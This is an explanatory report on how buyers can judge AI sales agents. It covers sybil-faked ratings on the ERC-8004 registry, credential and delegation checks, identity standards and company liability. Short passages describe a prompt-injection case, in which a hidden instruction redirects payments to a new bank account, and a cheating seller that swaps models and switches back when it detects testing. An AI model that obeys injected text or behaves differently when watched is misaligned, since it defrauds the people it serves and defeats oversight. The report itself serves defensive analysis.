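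The result assumes a fixed record of past dealings, but a patient attacker can add to the record by serving a few honest customers well. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) also shows that, under maximum flow, every sybil can score as high as the attacker, though no higher. In the example, the seller could report large purchases from 40 new agents of its own, and each would get a score of $200. A buyer who treats each score as a separate credit limit could end up prepaying them $8,000. To prevent this, the buyer would have to apply a single combined limit of $200 to all the agents whose scores depend on the printing firm's purchase.

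Maximum flow also gives a score of zero to any seller with no chain of dealings back to the buyer. In the $1,000 case, the buyer's principal has never heard of the seller, so even an honest seller may score zero.

Even in a market too large for any single trader to move prices, a principal that controls many identities may be able to profit by lying. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, studied this for an exchange called BRACE, in which participants swap bundles of indivisible goods without ordinary money. The gain one identity can make by misstating what it wants shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants, so it falls to about a tenth when the market grows a hundredfold. Nag proved that the same protection applies to principals if and only if each principal's share of all identities shrinks towards zero. A principal that keeps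 a fixed share, say 10%, can still profit from coordinated lies however large the market gets. If one principal's share approaches 100%, the exchange eventually has no workable prices.

These results assume that prices are unique and respond smoothly to small changes in demand. The condition about shares is also hard to meet where identities are free, because a principal can choose its own share by adding identities. Nag calculates how much an identity would have to cost to make adding them unprofitable.

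### The ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004 is the best-studied attempt to give agents a public reputation without a central authority. It is a technical standard for registries on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later.

An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing what the agent does. A reputation registry stores agents' ratings. The number is a token the owner can transfer, so an agent's identity could presumably be sold along with its ratings. The standard also describes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had launched one on these three blockchains by mid-May.

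Anyone can post a rating from a *wallet*, a blockchain account that is free to create, without proving that they ever dealt with the agent. The registry rejects ratings from the wallets of the agent's owner and authorised operators, but an owner can get around this by opening a new wallet.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They flagged reviewers as likely sybils if their wallets traced back to the same source of money. The table gives their main results and, in the last row, the cost of 40 ratings at the median fee.

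| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
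| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Fee for 40 ratings | $2.20 | $0.17 | $0.11 |

Most of the registered agents are little more than names. On Ethereum, 53% have no file at all. One stock description of a trading agent accounts for 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. The 3%, 4% and 15% of agents that Xiong and colleagues describe in their summary as having a "live" service are those whose files list a service. The share that would respond to a customer may be lower.

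Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings include no reference to a payment or a task. Because reviewers might have paid without saying so, Xiong and colleagues checked whether those on Base had ever made the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents there typically use. Only 6.2% had paid anyone this way.

The average score is also easy to move, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Under the standard, users are supposed to choose which reviewers to count instead of relying on a plain average, but the services meant to help them choose had not yet emerged. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent the extreme case, but an agent with 10 ratings averaging 80 could still reach 90 by adding 10 perfect scores, and the median agent would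 need only one.

If the seller in the $1,000 case had its 40 ratings on this registry, they could have cost between 11 cents and $2.20. If it used a new wallet for each rating, it would also have had to make a small transaction to send each one money for the fee. It could instead have used a single wallet, since the registry lets a reviewer rate the same agent repeatedly. On Base, one reviewer rated one agent 1,181 times.

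Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median had received 70 cents in total. If people fake ratings when so little is at stake, a seller hoping to collect $1,000 has far more reason to.

The registry may improve, since standards for AI agents on Ethereum are still young. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 13 were final. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal instead of each wallet, and requiring proof of a real transaction. They also suggest making reviewers put down a deposit that they lose if a rating is false. But deposits aren't a complete answer. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* considers systems in which one deposit backs several services, and proves that no rule for confiscating deposits can prevent both attacks by a single sybil and attacks by several.

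### Following the money

A new wallet can't pay the fee for a rating until someone sends it money. The blockchain records this first payment publicly. If wallet A makes the first payment to reviewer B, and B makes the first payment to reviewer C, Xiong and colleagues put B and C in the same group. They apply the same rule across all three blockchains. A seller who opens 40 wallets and funds them from one account is therefore easy to spot.

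But unrelated people can also have the same first funder. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from a large exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one wallet. A platform might also pay the first fee for all its users. Xiong and colleagues leave out payments from smart contracts for a similar reason, but without a list of exchange wallets, an analyst may not be able to tell them from anyone else's. They also found platforms that register agents for many users. One, Nookplot, received 6,975 agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Counting owners at registration would therefore have counted thousands of users as one.

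Comparing the group with the whole market helps show whether a shared first funder is unusual. If an exchange made the first payment to 30% of all wallets, about 12 of 40 unrelated raters would have it as their first funder, so finding 12 is not evidence that they are one party. If all 40 have it, chance is not a plausible explanation, but they might still be separate parties from a country where that exchange is popular.

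The percentages of flagged reviewers are best read as the share with a suspicious financial link, some of whom may be innocent. Among agents rated by both flagged and other reviewers, the flagged ratings raise scores on Ethereum by a median of 11 points, as one would expect if sellers were praising themselves. But they lower scores on BNB Smart Chain by a median of 9 points and make almost no difference on Base, which looks more like automated mass rating, or perhaps an attack on competitors.

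### Looking for similar behaviour

Reviewers' behaviour can support or weaken the suspicion that they are one party. Xiong and colleagues measured how many different agents each group of reviewers rated, how often its members rated the same agent again, and how much their scores varied. On Ethereum, one group of nine reviewers wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of these were perfect scores. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all the ratings there. Nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70.

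In the clearest case, on Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, and each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100. After that, 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. Eighty real customers would be unlikely to behave this way.

Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of common control among AI agents than among people. If 80 people post the same words at the same hour, someone has probably organised them. But 80 separate shops may rent the same purchasing agent from one supplier, and the agents may all post a rating in the same format after each delivery. A monitoring service that tests thousands of agents every day would also produce long runs of near-identical ratings, without any intention to deceive.

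Someone who knows about these checks can avoid them. The operator on Base had funded the 80 wallets through a smart contract, which the rule about first funders ignores. Xiong and colleagues found the operator only by examining who had triggered the contract's payments, which they managed for 155 of the 157 reviewers funded this way. A more careful attacker could withdraw money for each wallet from a different exchange, wait a few weeks, and vary the scores. A language model can easily write 40 reviews in different styles. The evidence from early 2026 is therefore mostly about people who made little effort to hide, probably because nobody was checking.

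Requiring proof of payment makes cheating more expensive, but only if somebody checks the proof. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that cited a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same percentage as among ratings with no evidence. Reviewers can write anything in the payment field, and even a real payment may be from the seller to itself. If a marketplace charges 5% commission, 40 sham sales of $25 each cost the seller $50, because the rest of the money comes back. That is more than 20 times the cost of 40 ratings on Ethereum, but still little to spend for a chance at $1,000.

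### Counting verified principals

A more direct method is to ask each rater for a credential that binds it to a verified principal, and to count principals instead of wallets. One shop with 40 wallets would then count once, while two shops that use the same software would still count separately. It would also be much harder for an attacker to adapt, since they would need 40 people or companies that can pass the checks.

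An attacker can still pose as several parties by borrowing names from friends, buying stolen identities or setting up companies. The market also has to decide what counts as one party. Five subsidiaries of one parent company may be separate borrowers, but they shouldn't count as five independent customers of a sixth subsidiary.

Separate raters can still agree to praise the same seller. Yokoo and colleagues treat false names as a restricted form of collusion, and verifying principals does not prevent the other forms. Verification also requires honest customers to reveal who they are, at least to whoever does the checking, before they can leave a review.

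### Why proof of personhood is not enough

Websites have long had a related problem with people who open many accounts. One proposed solution is *proof of personhood*, a credential showing that its holder is a human who hasn't enrolled before. The issuer might check each applicant in person or scan their iris. This method relies on facts about people that aren't true of software, including AI agents.

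The older tests for humans don't work for agents. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, but a market for AI agents has to admit programs. Conitzer and Yokoo describe attempts to design a test that a person could pass once but not twice, because memories of the first attempt would confuse them. The results with human subjects were not nearly good enough to use. The idea fails completely with agents, because an operator can restart an agent from a saved copy that has never seen the test.

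An agent has no iris to scan, so the credential has to belong to a human behind it. But one verified human can launch 1,000 agents, and each can truthfully say that a unique human is behind it. A market could limit each person to one agent, but this would stop a business from openly running 200 agents for good reasons.

Companies are a further difficulty because they aren't human. If a manager's credential covers all of a company's agents, the manager may be unable to take part as a private customer. If employees can use their own credentials, a firm with 500 staff can appear as 500 independent parties. People can also sell or lend their credentials, so a real credential can describe someone who has no control over the agent. Even the credential of someone who does control the agent doesn't necessarily identify who would pay compensation if goods never arrived.

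Proof of personhood can still help limit votes and ratings. An issuer can design the credential so that it produces the same pseudonym each time a person uses it in a particular market. The market could then let people run as many agents as they like while counting only one rating per person, without learning anyone's name.

### What the 40 ratings are worth

The buyer in the $1,000 case needs to be 83% sure of delivery before it prepays, but in the earlier example only 75% of sellers who name nobody deliver. The odds of delivery start at 3 to 1 and need to reach 5 to 1, so the ratings justify prepaying only if they are at least 1.67 times as common among honest sellers as among cheats.

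Suppose every honest seller has 40 good ratings. The buyer should then prepay only if fewer than 60% of cheats can also show 40. If ratings cost as little as they do on ERC-8004, nearly all cheats can, so the buyer should ignore the number of ratings.

Some of the individual ratings may be worth more. The buyer's agent can count the wallets behind them, treat any that share an unusual funder or a distinctive pattern as one, and check whether the remaining reviewers paid the seller. It can also look for reviewers the buyer's principal already knows. Three ratings from established companies unconnected to the seller would be better evidence than 40 from strangers, because a cheat would have to deceive or recruit three real businesses to get them. If no ratings pass these checks, the estimate stays at 75% and the buyer shouldn't pay in advance.

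## Tracing an agent to whoever answers for it

If the goods never arrive, the buyer needs someone to sue or report, and forty anonymous ratings don't identify anyone. Suppose the seller's agent now uses a credential to claim that it acts for Northlight, a second-hand camera dealer, and may accept orders of up to $2,000 in the dealer's name until Friday. The buyer's agent can check each part of this claim almost instantly, but each check proves less than it seems to.

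### Checking a signed credential

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The private key produces a signature that matches one exact text, and anyone with the public key can check the match. If somebody changes $2,000 to $20,000 in the text, the signature no longer matches. So a valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this text, but not that the text is true.

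A credential is a file, so anyone who receives it can copy it. The issuer therefore writes the agent's public key into the credential. The buyer then sends the agent a new random number, and the agent signs it with the matching private key. Someone who has copied the credential can't produce this signature unless they have also stolen the private key.

The buyer then has to decide whether to trust the issuer, since anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a credential in Northlight's name. Sharif (2026) points out in *Agent Identity Framework* that if an agent signs with a key it made itself, the signature gives the other side no reason to believe its claims. The buyer needs to have compiled a list of trusted issuers before the deal, much as a web browser comes with a list of organisations that vouch for websites. Even a trusted issuer may not have examined Northlight carefully.

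The next thing to check is the scope of the agent's authority. A $1,000 order is within the $2,000 limit for each order, but that limit doesn't cap the total. An agent with this credential could collect $1,000 from each of 500 buyers in an afternoon. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that sets aside part of an overall limit before each transaction, then issues a single-use permission. This works only if every transaction passes through the same record.

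Finally, the buyer checks whether the credential has expired or the issuer has revoked it. If a thief copies the private key on Monday and Northlight doesn't notice until Wednesday, the thief will pass every check on Tuesday.

| Check | What success proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature on the credential | Nobody has altered the text since the issuer's key signed it | Whether the text is true |
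| Signature on a fresh number | The agent can use the private key that goes with the credential | Whether the key is stolen or rented |
| Issuer | An organisation the buyer trusts vouched for Northlight | How carefully it looked |
| Scope | The credential covers this order | How many other orders the agent is taking |
| Expiry and revocation | The authority hasn't run out and the issuer hasn't cancelled it | Problems that nobody has reported yet |

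An agent can pass all of these checks and still do its job badly, for example by sending the wrong lens. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats reliability as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Proposals for agent credentials

The most concrete design extends the login systems that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets one online service use a person's account at another, for example so that a calendar can read an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on both with three *tokens*, which are small digital files that a service can verify:

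- The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token describing the user.
- The user registers the agent with the same provider. This produces a token describing the agent, which can include its capabilities and known limitations.
- The user signs a delegation token, which authorises this agent to act for this user. It sets the limits and the expiry date and can give an address for checking revocation.

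The delegation token refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach one agent's permission to a different agent. A shop that trusts the identity provider can then verify all three.

Writing down the limits is harder. South and colleagues separate limits on tasks ("sell used lenses") from limits on resources ("issue invoices from this account only"). Ordinary software can reliably enforce resource limits. A plain-language instruction such as "don't share sensitive data" is easier to write, but a language model may misread it, or an attacker may get the model to ignore it. As a compromise, they propose that a language model translate the user's instructions into strict rules, which the user then reviews. Asking the user to approve every action would lead to what they call prompt fatigue, in which people click "yes" without reading.

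In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose *identity binding*, which links an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to its registered owner. *Certification* would add signed claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether a human reviews its actions. An *agent ID* would identify one running copy of an agent and carry these certificates. If an agent split a harmful job among several sub-agents, the ID could help investigators connect the sub-agents.

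Certification is the most ambitious of these ideas and the hardest to do honestly. Chan and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to put useful bounds on the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule, and that claims about future behaviour can go out of date as the agent keeps running. A certified claim that a human approves every sale over $500 would be easier to audit than a claim that the agent is trustworthy.

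### Adopted standards and drafts

Many documents with "agent identity" in their titles are only proposals. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, lets individuals post drafts that expire after six months. Sharif's framework is one of these drafts. Another is Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, which covers permission that passes through several agents. It comes from employees of Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, but it has the same status as any other individual draft.

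*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has gone further than the other proposals. It explains how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. In April, Otsuka and colleagues described it as an individual draft with unfinished security sections. By September, a draft called AIMS had replaced it, and a working group had agreed to develop the new text, which can still change or fail.

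The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents inside organisations. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), but the project was still only planned in November. Its first phase also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as the seller's agent in the $1,000 case.

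In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, describes a gap between the detailed answers that agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have installed. One of its proposed remedies is to ask a human for consent through a separate channel. Otsuka and colleagues doubt this remedy because people can't answer as fast as agents can ask.

| Document | Status | Use to a counterparty |
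| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | Adopted and widely used | Verify one step of delegation |
| Verifiable Credentials, from the web standards body W3C | Adopted | A common format for signed claims |
| NIST guidance on protecting tokens | Final since September 15, 2026 | Makes stolen tokens less likely, if issuers follow it |
| AIMS | IETF working-group draft | Would show how to combine existing standards for agents |
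| Frameworks by Sharif and by Liu and colleagues | Individual drafts | Ideas only |
| NIST's agent identity project | Planned | None yet for agents from outside an organisation |

Agents already communicate through two popular protocols that leave identity largely to other systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects them to each other. *AIP* (2026) notes that when one agent hands a task to another, neither protocol checks the first agent's authority, limits the second agent's, or records the handover. In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks. Sharif works for a security company and is promoting a remedy, but the figure fits what others report.

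### "Know your agent" schemes in late 2026

"Know your agent" checks cover who an agent is, whom it acts for and what it may do. The name comes from the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their customers. Otsuka and colleagues found that companies selling these checks use incompatible credential formats and trust different issuers, so one service may not recognise an agent that another does.

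Payment companies have made the most progress. *Provable Authority* describes three of their schemes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's permission in a signed *mandate* tied to the contents of one transaction, and returns a receipt. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant verify an agent. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises the checkout. Mastercard also has a framework, Verifiable Intent. When many transactions happen at once, an attacker may present the same signed mandate twice. Researchers have proposed an extension to Google's protocol that makes each mandate work only once.

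Daly (2026) describes two pilots in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*. In the first, an agent makes live payments on a business's approved invoices. Billtrust, which serves suppliers, recognises the agent through Visa's protocol, and BILL, which serves buyers, then completes the payment.

The other pilot involves Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, and the South Korean card issuer Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed a euro account in Frankfurt and could request a currency exchange when the balance needed it. A Kinexys agent verified the identity and authority of Hyundai Card's agent and checked each request against a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed in advance. The Kinexys agent could then make the trade, refuse it, or pass it to a human. The test involved only these two agents, and later phases are meant to add more.

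In both pilots, the companies already knew each other and the agents did narrowly limited tasks. Daly gives no figures for payment volume or fraud, so the pilots show that the checks can run, but not how many cheaters they would stop. Daly also considers the pilots far from the point where agents could choose suppliers and negotiate terms on their own.

A more basic reason these schemes don't settle the $1,000 case is that they mostly help a merchant or bank decide whether to accept an agent that is spending money, while the buyer here has to judge one that is collecting it. A mandate proves that the buyer agreed to pay, but it doesn't show that Northlight has a lens to send. The buyer gets more protection from the older checks that banks and card companies make before they let a shop take cards.

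Many agents may not identify themselves. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) explains that an agent working inside its user's own browser or phone can look the same to a shop as the user does. Anti-fraud systems can also mistake honest agents for fraudsters. Daly quotes an executive at a payments firm who notes that a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server looks suspicious but is routine for an honest agent. Loosemore therefore recommends that organisations check credentials where they exist and limit what anyone can do without them, for instance by capping spending and requiring fresh confirmation before anything irreversible.

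### Finding out which model is running

A payment credential usually shows who the agent acts for and what it is allowed to do, but may include no information about the model it runs on. That matters little when the agent is selling a lens, but a great deal when it is selling a security audit that the buyer can't easily judge.

A builder can identify a model by its *hash*, a short code computed from the model's files. Changing a single number in the model changes the hash. But a seller can send the hash of an approved model while running a cheaper one. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) call this model swapping and propose comparing the agent's behaviour over time with what is expected of the declared model.

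This kind of *fingerprinting* can work quite well. LLMmap, a tool published in 2024, could identify which of 42 model versions it was querying with more than 95% accuracy after about eight exchanges. But when swaps are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most of the sellers flagged are honest. Suppose a test is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, and 20 of 1,000 sellers have swapped their models. The test catches 19 of them but also flags 49 honest sellers, so only 28% of the flagged sellers have swapped models. A flag would be a good enough reason to ask a seller more questions, but a poor reason to refuse to deal.

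A determined cheat can also switch to the declared model whenever the questions look like a test. An honest operator may change the agent's behaviour by rewriting its instructions, without changing the model. Otsuka and colleagues add that the same model can give different answers to the same question, so the test has to compare patterns across many answers.

*Hardware attestation* gives more direct evidence of what the seller loaded. A special chip computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key built in by the manufacturer. The buyer can compare the signed hash with that of the declared model. The buyer then has to trust the chip instead of the seller's word, and the hash has to cover the agent's instructions as well as its model.

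A seller who owns the server also has physical access to the chip. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel server chips they had physical access to, in an attack called TEE.fail. A dishonest seller with such a key can sign a false report. An attestation from a large cloud provider is therefore stronger evidence than one from a server in the seller's office, since the seller can't easily open up the provider's machines, but the buyer then has to trust the provider too.

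Some products provide less assurance than their names suggest. SPIFFE, a widely used system, issues identities to running programs, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that it authenticates the software's container and not its contents. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that hardware monitoring of agents is optional on Nvidia's new safety platform. This monitoring helps outsiders only if the operator turns it on and shares the results.

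### Following a chain of agents

Suppose Northlight's stock-control agent launched the sales agent, which then launches a third agent to arrange delivery. The buyer would want to be able to trace each agent's credential back to Northlight.

Under the usual rule, each agent in the chain can pass on no more authority than it received. If Northlight lets the stock agent handle orders of up to $5,000, that agent can give the sales agent a limit of $2,000, and the sales agent can give the delivery agent $50 for postage. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that enforce this rule cryptographically, so an agent that tries to pass on more than it received produces an invalid credential.

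The rule has a loophole if the limits apply separately to each agent. The stock agent could launch 100 sales agents with a limit of $2,000 each, and together they could take $200,000. Northlight would also need a budget shared by all the agents. A valid chain also doesn't prove that each agent passed on the right instructions. The stock agent might tell the sales agent that a lens is in the warehouse when it isn't.

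*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification of every agent after it. For example, if nobody can verify the stock agent in a purchase, a perfect credential for the delivery agent after it doesn't help the buyer.

Cancelling authority is also more complicated in a chain. Northlight's delivery agent might take orders from both the sales agent and a returns agent. If Northlight revokes the sales agent's authority, the delivery agent should stop handling new sales but carry on with returns. *Rethinking Access Control* describes a system called VERA that does this by cancelling one link and letting a shared agent keep working as long as another valid path reaches it. A buyer's agent would have to check the path behind its own order, because the delivery agent's remaining permission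 might come from a different path.

### Developers as shadow principals

Even a complete chain can leave out a company with great influence over the deal. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls the developers that design, build and market agents *shadow principals*. An agent is supposed to act for its user, but its developer continues to shape what it does, extensively and in ways that are hard to see. The developer has only partial control, because the user's instructions also affect what the agent does.

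The start-up behind Northlight's sales agent might also supply the buyer's shopping agent. It might earn a commission on every completed sale, and so tune both agents to reach agreement quickly. The credentials would correctly name Northlight and the buyer as the principals, but neither would mention the start-up, the only company that profits whether or not the deal is good.

Lee argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for reasoning about the developer's role in a transaction, and would adapt the law rather than abandon it. In the meantime, a counterparty can examine that role by asking who built the agent, who can change it remotely, and whether the developer earns money from the deal. The answers matter most when an agent gives advice or chooses between suppliers, because the developer has more room to bias the result than in a simple sale with a fixed price and clear terms.

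Naming the developer in a credential would not make the developer liable. The AI laboratory that trained Northlight's model, for example, hasn't promised to deliver a lens. If a credential lists three companies but not what each has agreed to be responsible for, a buyer may think it can sue all three when it can sue only one.

### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

The simplest way to defeat the checks is to steal a private key, as someone could have done with the exposed access keys on Moltbook. If several agents share one key, an intruder is hard to notice, and one agent is hard to cut off without stopping the rest. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting tokens from attackers. Short expiry times also help, because a token that lasts ten minutes is much less useful to a thief than one that lasts a year.

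A rented credential is harder to detect than a stolen one, since the real owner cooperates. Delivery apps have faced this problem for years, with couriers who have passed the checks letting other people work under their accounts. An agent's owner could do the same by signing whatever a customer sends, without handing over the private key. The owner has no reason to report the credential, so it won't appear on any revocation list.

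The best defence is probably to make the named principal responsible for everything done under its credential. A business that might have to refund $50,000 is unlikely to rent out its name for $200. That responsibility doesn't deter a person or company with nothing to lose.

An attacker may not need the credential. Many agents can't reliably separate instructions from other text they read, so an attacker can redirect them by hiding a sentence on a web page or in a message, a technique called *prompt injection*. For example, a message to Northlight's sales agent could contain a hidden instruction to send customers a new bank account number. All five checks would still succeed, because the agent is genuine, its key is safe and Northlight did authorise it to sell. Loosemore expects a hijacked agent to exceed its permission, which a service's checks can catch. Here the sale is within the permission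 and only the account number is wrong, so the buyer needs a further rule, such as paying only into an account that the credential lists as Northlight's.

Issuers can also be careless or have the wrong incentives. TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, sold privacy seals to websites. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that it often did none of the checks it claimed to do, and that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. This makes sense because a dishonest site has more to gain from a seal than a site that people already trust.

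The same could happen to agents. Suppose 75 of 100 sellers are honest, and an issuer approves anyone who pays. If 15 of the honest sellers and 20 of the 25 cheats buy its credential, only 43% of the sellers that hold it are honest. A buyer who didn't know whether a seller had the credential would put the chance that the seller is honest at 75%, so seeing the credential should make the buyer more suspicious. An issuer's name is useful only if the issuer refuses some applicants and loses something when it approves a cheat. Audits help get issuers to refuse applicants, and a duty to compensate victims would help give issuers something to lose.

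### Privacy and the power of issuers

Requiring every agent to name its principal would expose many people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues list threats to personal safety and the loss of protection for whistleblowers among the harms. Attackers could also use leaked records to find agents that control a lot of money. In the $1,000 case the harm is milder, but a seller who is raising money for medical bills may still not want every potential customer to know their name and what they are selling.

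*Selective disclosure* lets an agent prove some facts while hiding others. The issuer replaces each fact in the credential with a hash of that fact combined with a random number, and signs the list of hashes. The agent reveals only the facts it chooses, along with their random numbers. The buyer recomputes those hashes and checks that they are on the signed list. Northlight's agent could prove that it acts for a registered business with insurance for unfulfilled orders, without revealing which business. In April 2026, the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* still listed one common format for this as a working-group draft.

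If an agent uses one credential many times, two buyers who see the same list of hashes can work out that they dealt with the same seller. To prevent this, the issuer would have to supply a batch of single-use credentials. Checking whether a credential has been revoked can also leak information, because a buyer who asks the issuer about one particular credential reveals where the agent is trading. The issuer can avoid this by publishing its whole list of revoked credentials for anyone to download.

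The larger problem is that a buyer can't sue a seller known only as "a registered business". Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the principal's identity and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. With this arrangement, called *escrowed identity*, sellers stay private unless there is a dispute, so a dishonest one can't count on staying hidden.

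Someone then has to decide when to reveal the seller's name. If a complaint is enough, a stalker or a competitor could buy something cheap and complain in order to unmask the seller. If it takes a court order, the legal costs could exceed the $1,000. An arbitrator could handle small cases, but it might be better still for the intermediary to refund the buyer and recover the money from the seller, so that the buyer doesn't need the name to get its money back. A buyer who has to check the seller against sanctions lists can't do so without the name, so the intermediary would have to run that check too, and the buyer would want proof that it had.

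The objection about power is harder to answer. An issuer that most shops rely on could shut a trader out of the market by refusing a credential or revoking one after a business dispute. Loosemore's rule for agents that arrive through a declared channel is "No signature, no entry". This is sensible for a bank, but harsh on a hobbyist with a homemade agent. Otsuka and colleagues see a risk that the web will split into two tiers.

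Defenders of common standards want to prevent any one company from controlling access. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues that no single company can vouch for every agent, or should try. Shikiar has an interest in the answer because he heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. But an open standard sets only the format of a credential. If buyers accept just three issuers, those three still decide who can trade.

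Ramil and colleagues would let agents create their own identifiers, so no central registrar could refuse them one. Such an identifier can prove that the same keyholder has returned, and an agent could attach a credential from any issuer to it. On its own, a self-made identifier doesn't tell a cheated buyer whom to pursue. Engineering can't entirely remove the trade-off between independence from issuers and having a name that somebody has checked.

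A buyer can reduce the harm by asking for no more than the deal requires. It doesn't need a name for a $10 purchase or one that goes through escrow, but it needs a name or a guarantor for a $1,000 prepayment. It should then accept credentials from several issuers and let a seller who has no credential offer different terms. Governments could require large issuers to explain why they refused someone a credential and to allow an appeal, as they do for some other services that people can't easily do without.

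### Whether Northlight's credential is enough

Suppose again that 95% of sellers who name a traceable company deliver, and that anyone using a stolen or rented credential delivers nothing. The buyer still needs an 83% chance of delivery before it pays in advance, so it must be at least 88% sure that the seller is the credential's rightful holder (0.88 × 95% is about 83%). On average, the buyer gains $83 from the deal if it is 95% sure and loses $31 if it is 85% sure.

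A credential from an issuer the buyer has never heard of does little to reach that level. A careful issuer, a fresh signature and a recent revocation check might reach it, and a phone call would add a good deal more. The buyer should look up Northlight's number rather than take it from the agent, and ask whether the order and the bank account are genuine. One call would have saved the art dealer who bought the painting from Wertz. A call can expose a stolen key or a hijacked agent, but not a dealer who has rented out its name and is willing to lie about it.

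## Looking behind a company that owns the agent

Suppose a person at Northlight answers the buyer's call, confirms the order and reads out the bank account number that the credential lists. The buyer now knows that the agent acts for Northlight LLC, which registered as a company eight months ago. If the lens never arrives, Northlight will owe the buyer $1,000, but its owners will normally owe nothing. The buyer's chances of recovering the money then depend on what assets the company has and whether a court would make anyone else pay.

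### Why owners don't pay a company's debts

Lawyers call this protection *limited liability*. Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, gives the basic rule that shareholders risk only the capital they contribute in exchange for their shares. If Northlight's owner put in $2,000, that is the most the owner can lose.

The rule encourages people to invest. A cautious person might not put $2,000 into a promising business if a small chance of failure could cost them their home. The rule also makes stock markets workable, because without it each shareholder would have to worry about how rich the others were. But there are alternatives to full limited liability. Until 1931, someone who owned 10% of the stock of a California company was liable for 10% of what the company owed each creditor.

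Limited liability also applies when a company has, in effect, only one owner. In *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897), a leather merchant had set up a company whose other shareholders were his wife and five children. When it failed, a creditor argued that the company was a sham, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed.

The cost falls on creditors, some of whom can protect themselves. A bank can charge a risky company more interest or demand security. Someone hit by the company's van can't do either, and a small customer who knows little about the company is not much better protected.

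Suppose Northlight starts with $2,000 and its agent collects $1,000 from each of 500 buyers. Northlight then pays its owner $490,000 in "management fees" and closes. It has $12,000 left and owes $500,000, so each buyer gets $24. American law restricts such payments, and creditors can sue to recover money that a company moved out of their reach. But someone has to find the money and pay for the lawsuit, and few people would do that for $976. Buyers can lose just as much when the owner is honest. If Northlight had spent the $490,000 on an uninsured shipment that sank, they would also get $24 each.

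### Finding the human owner

A beneficial-ownership check traces a company's ownership up to human beings. For example, if Harbour Holdings owns 60% of Northlight, the buyer's agent has to find out who owns Harbour Holdings, and do the same for any further companies.

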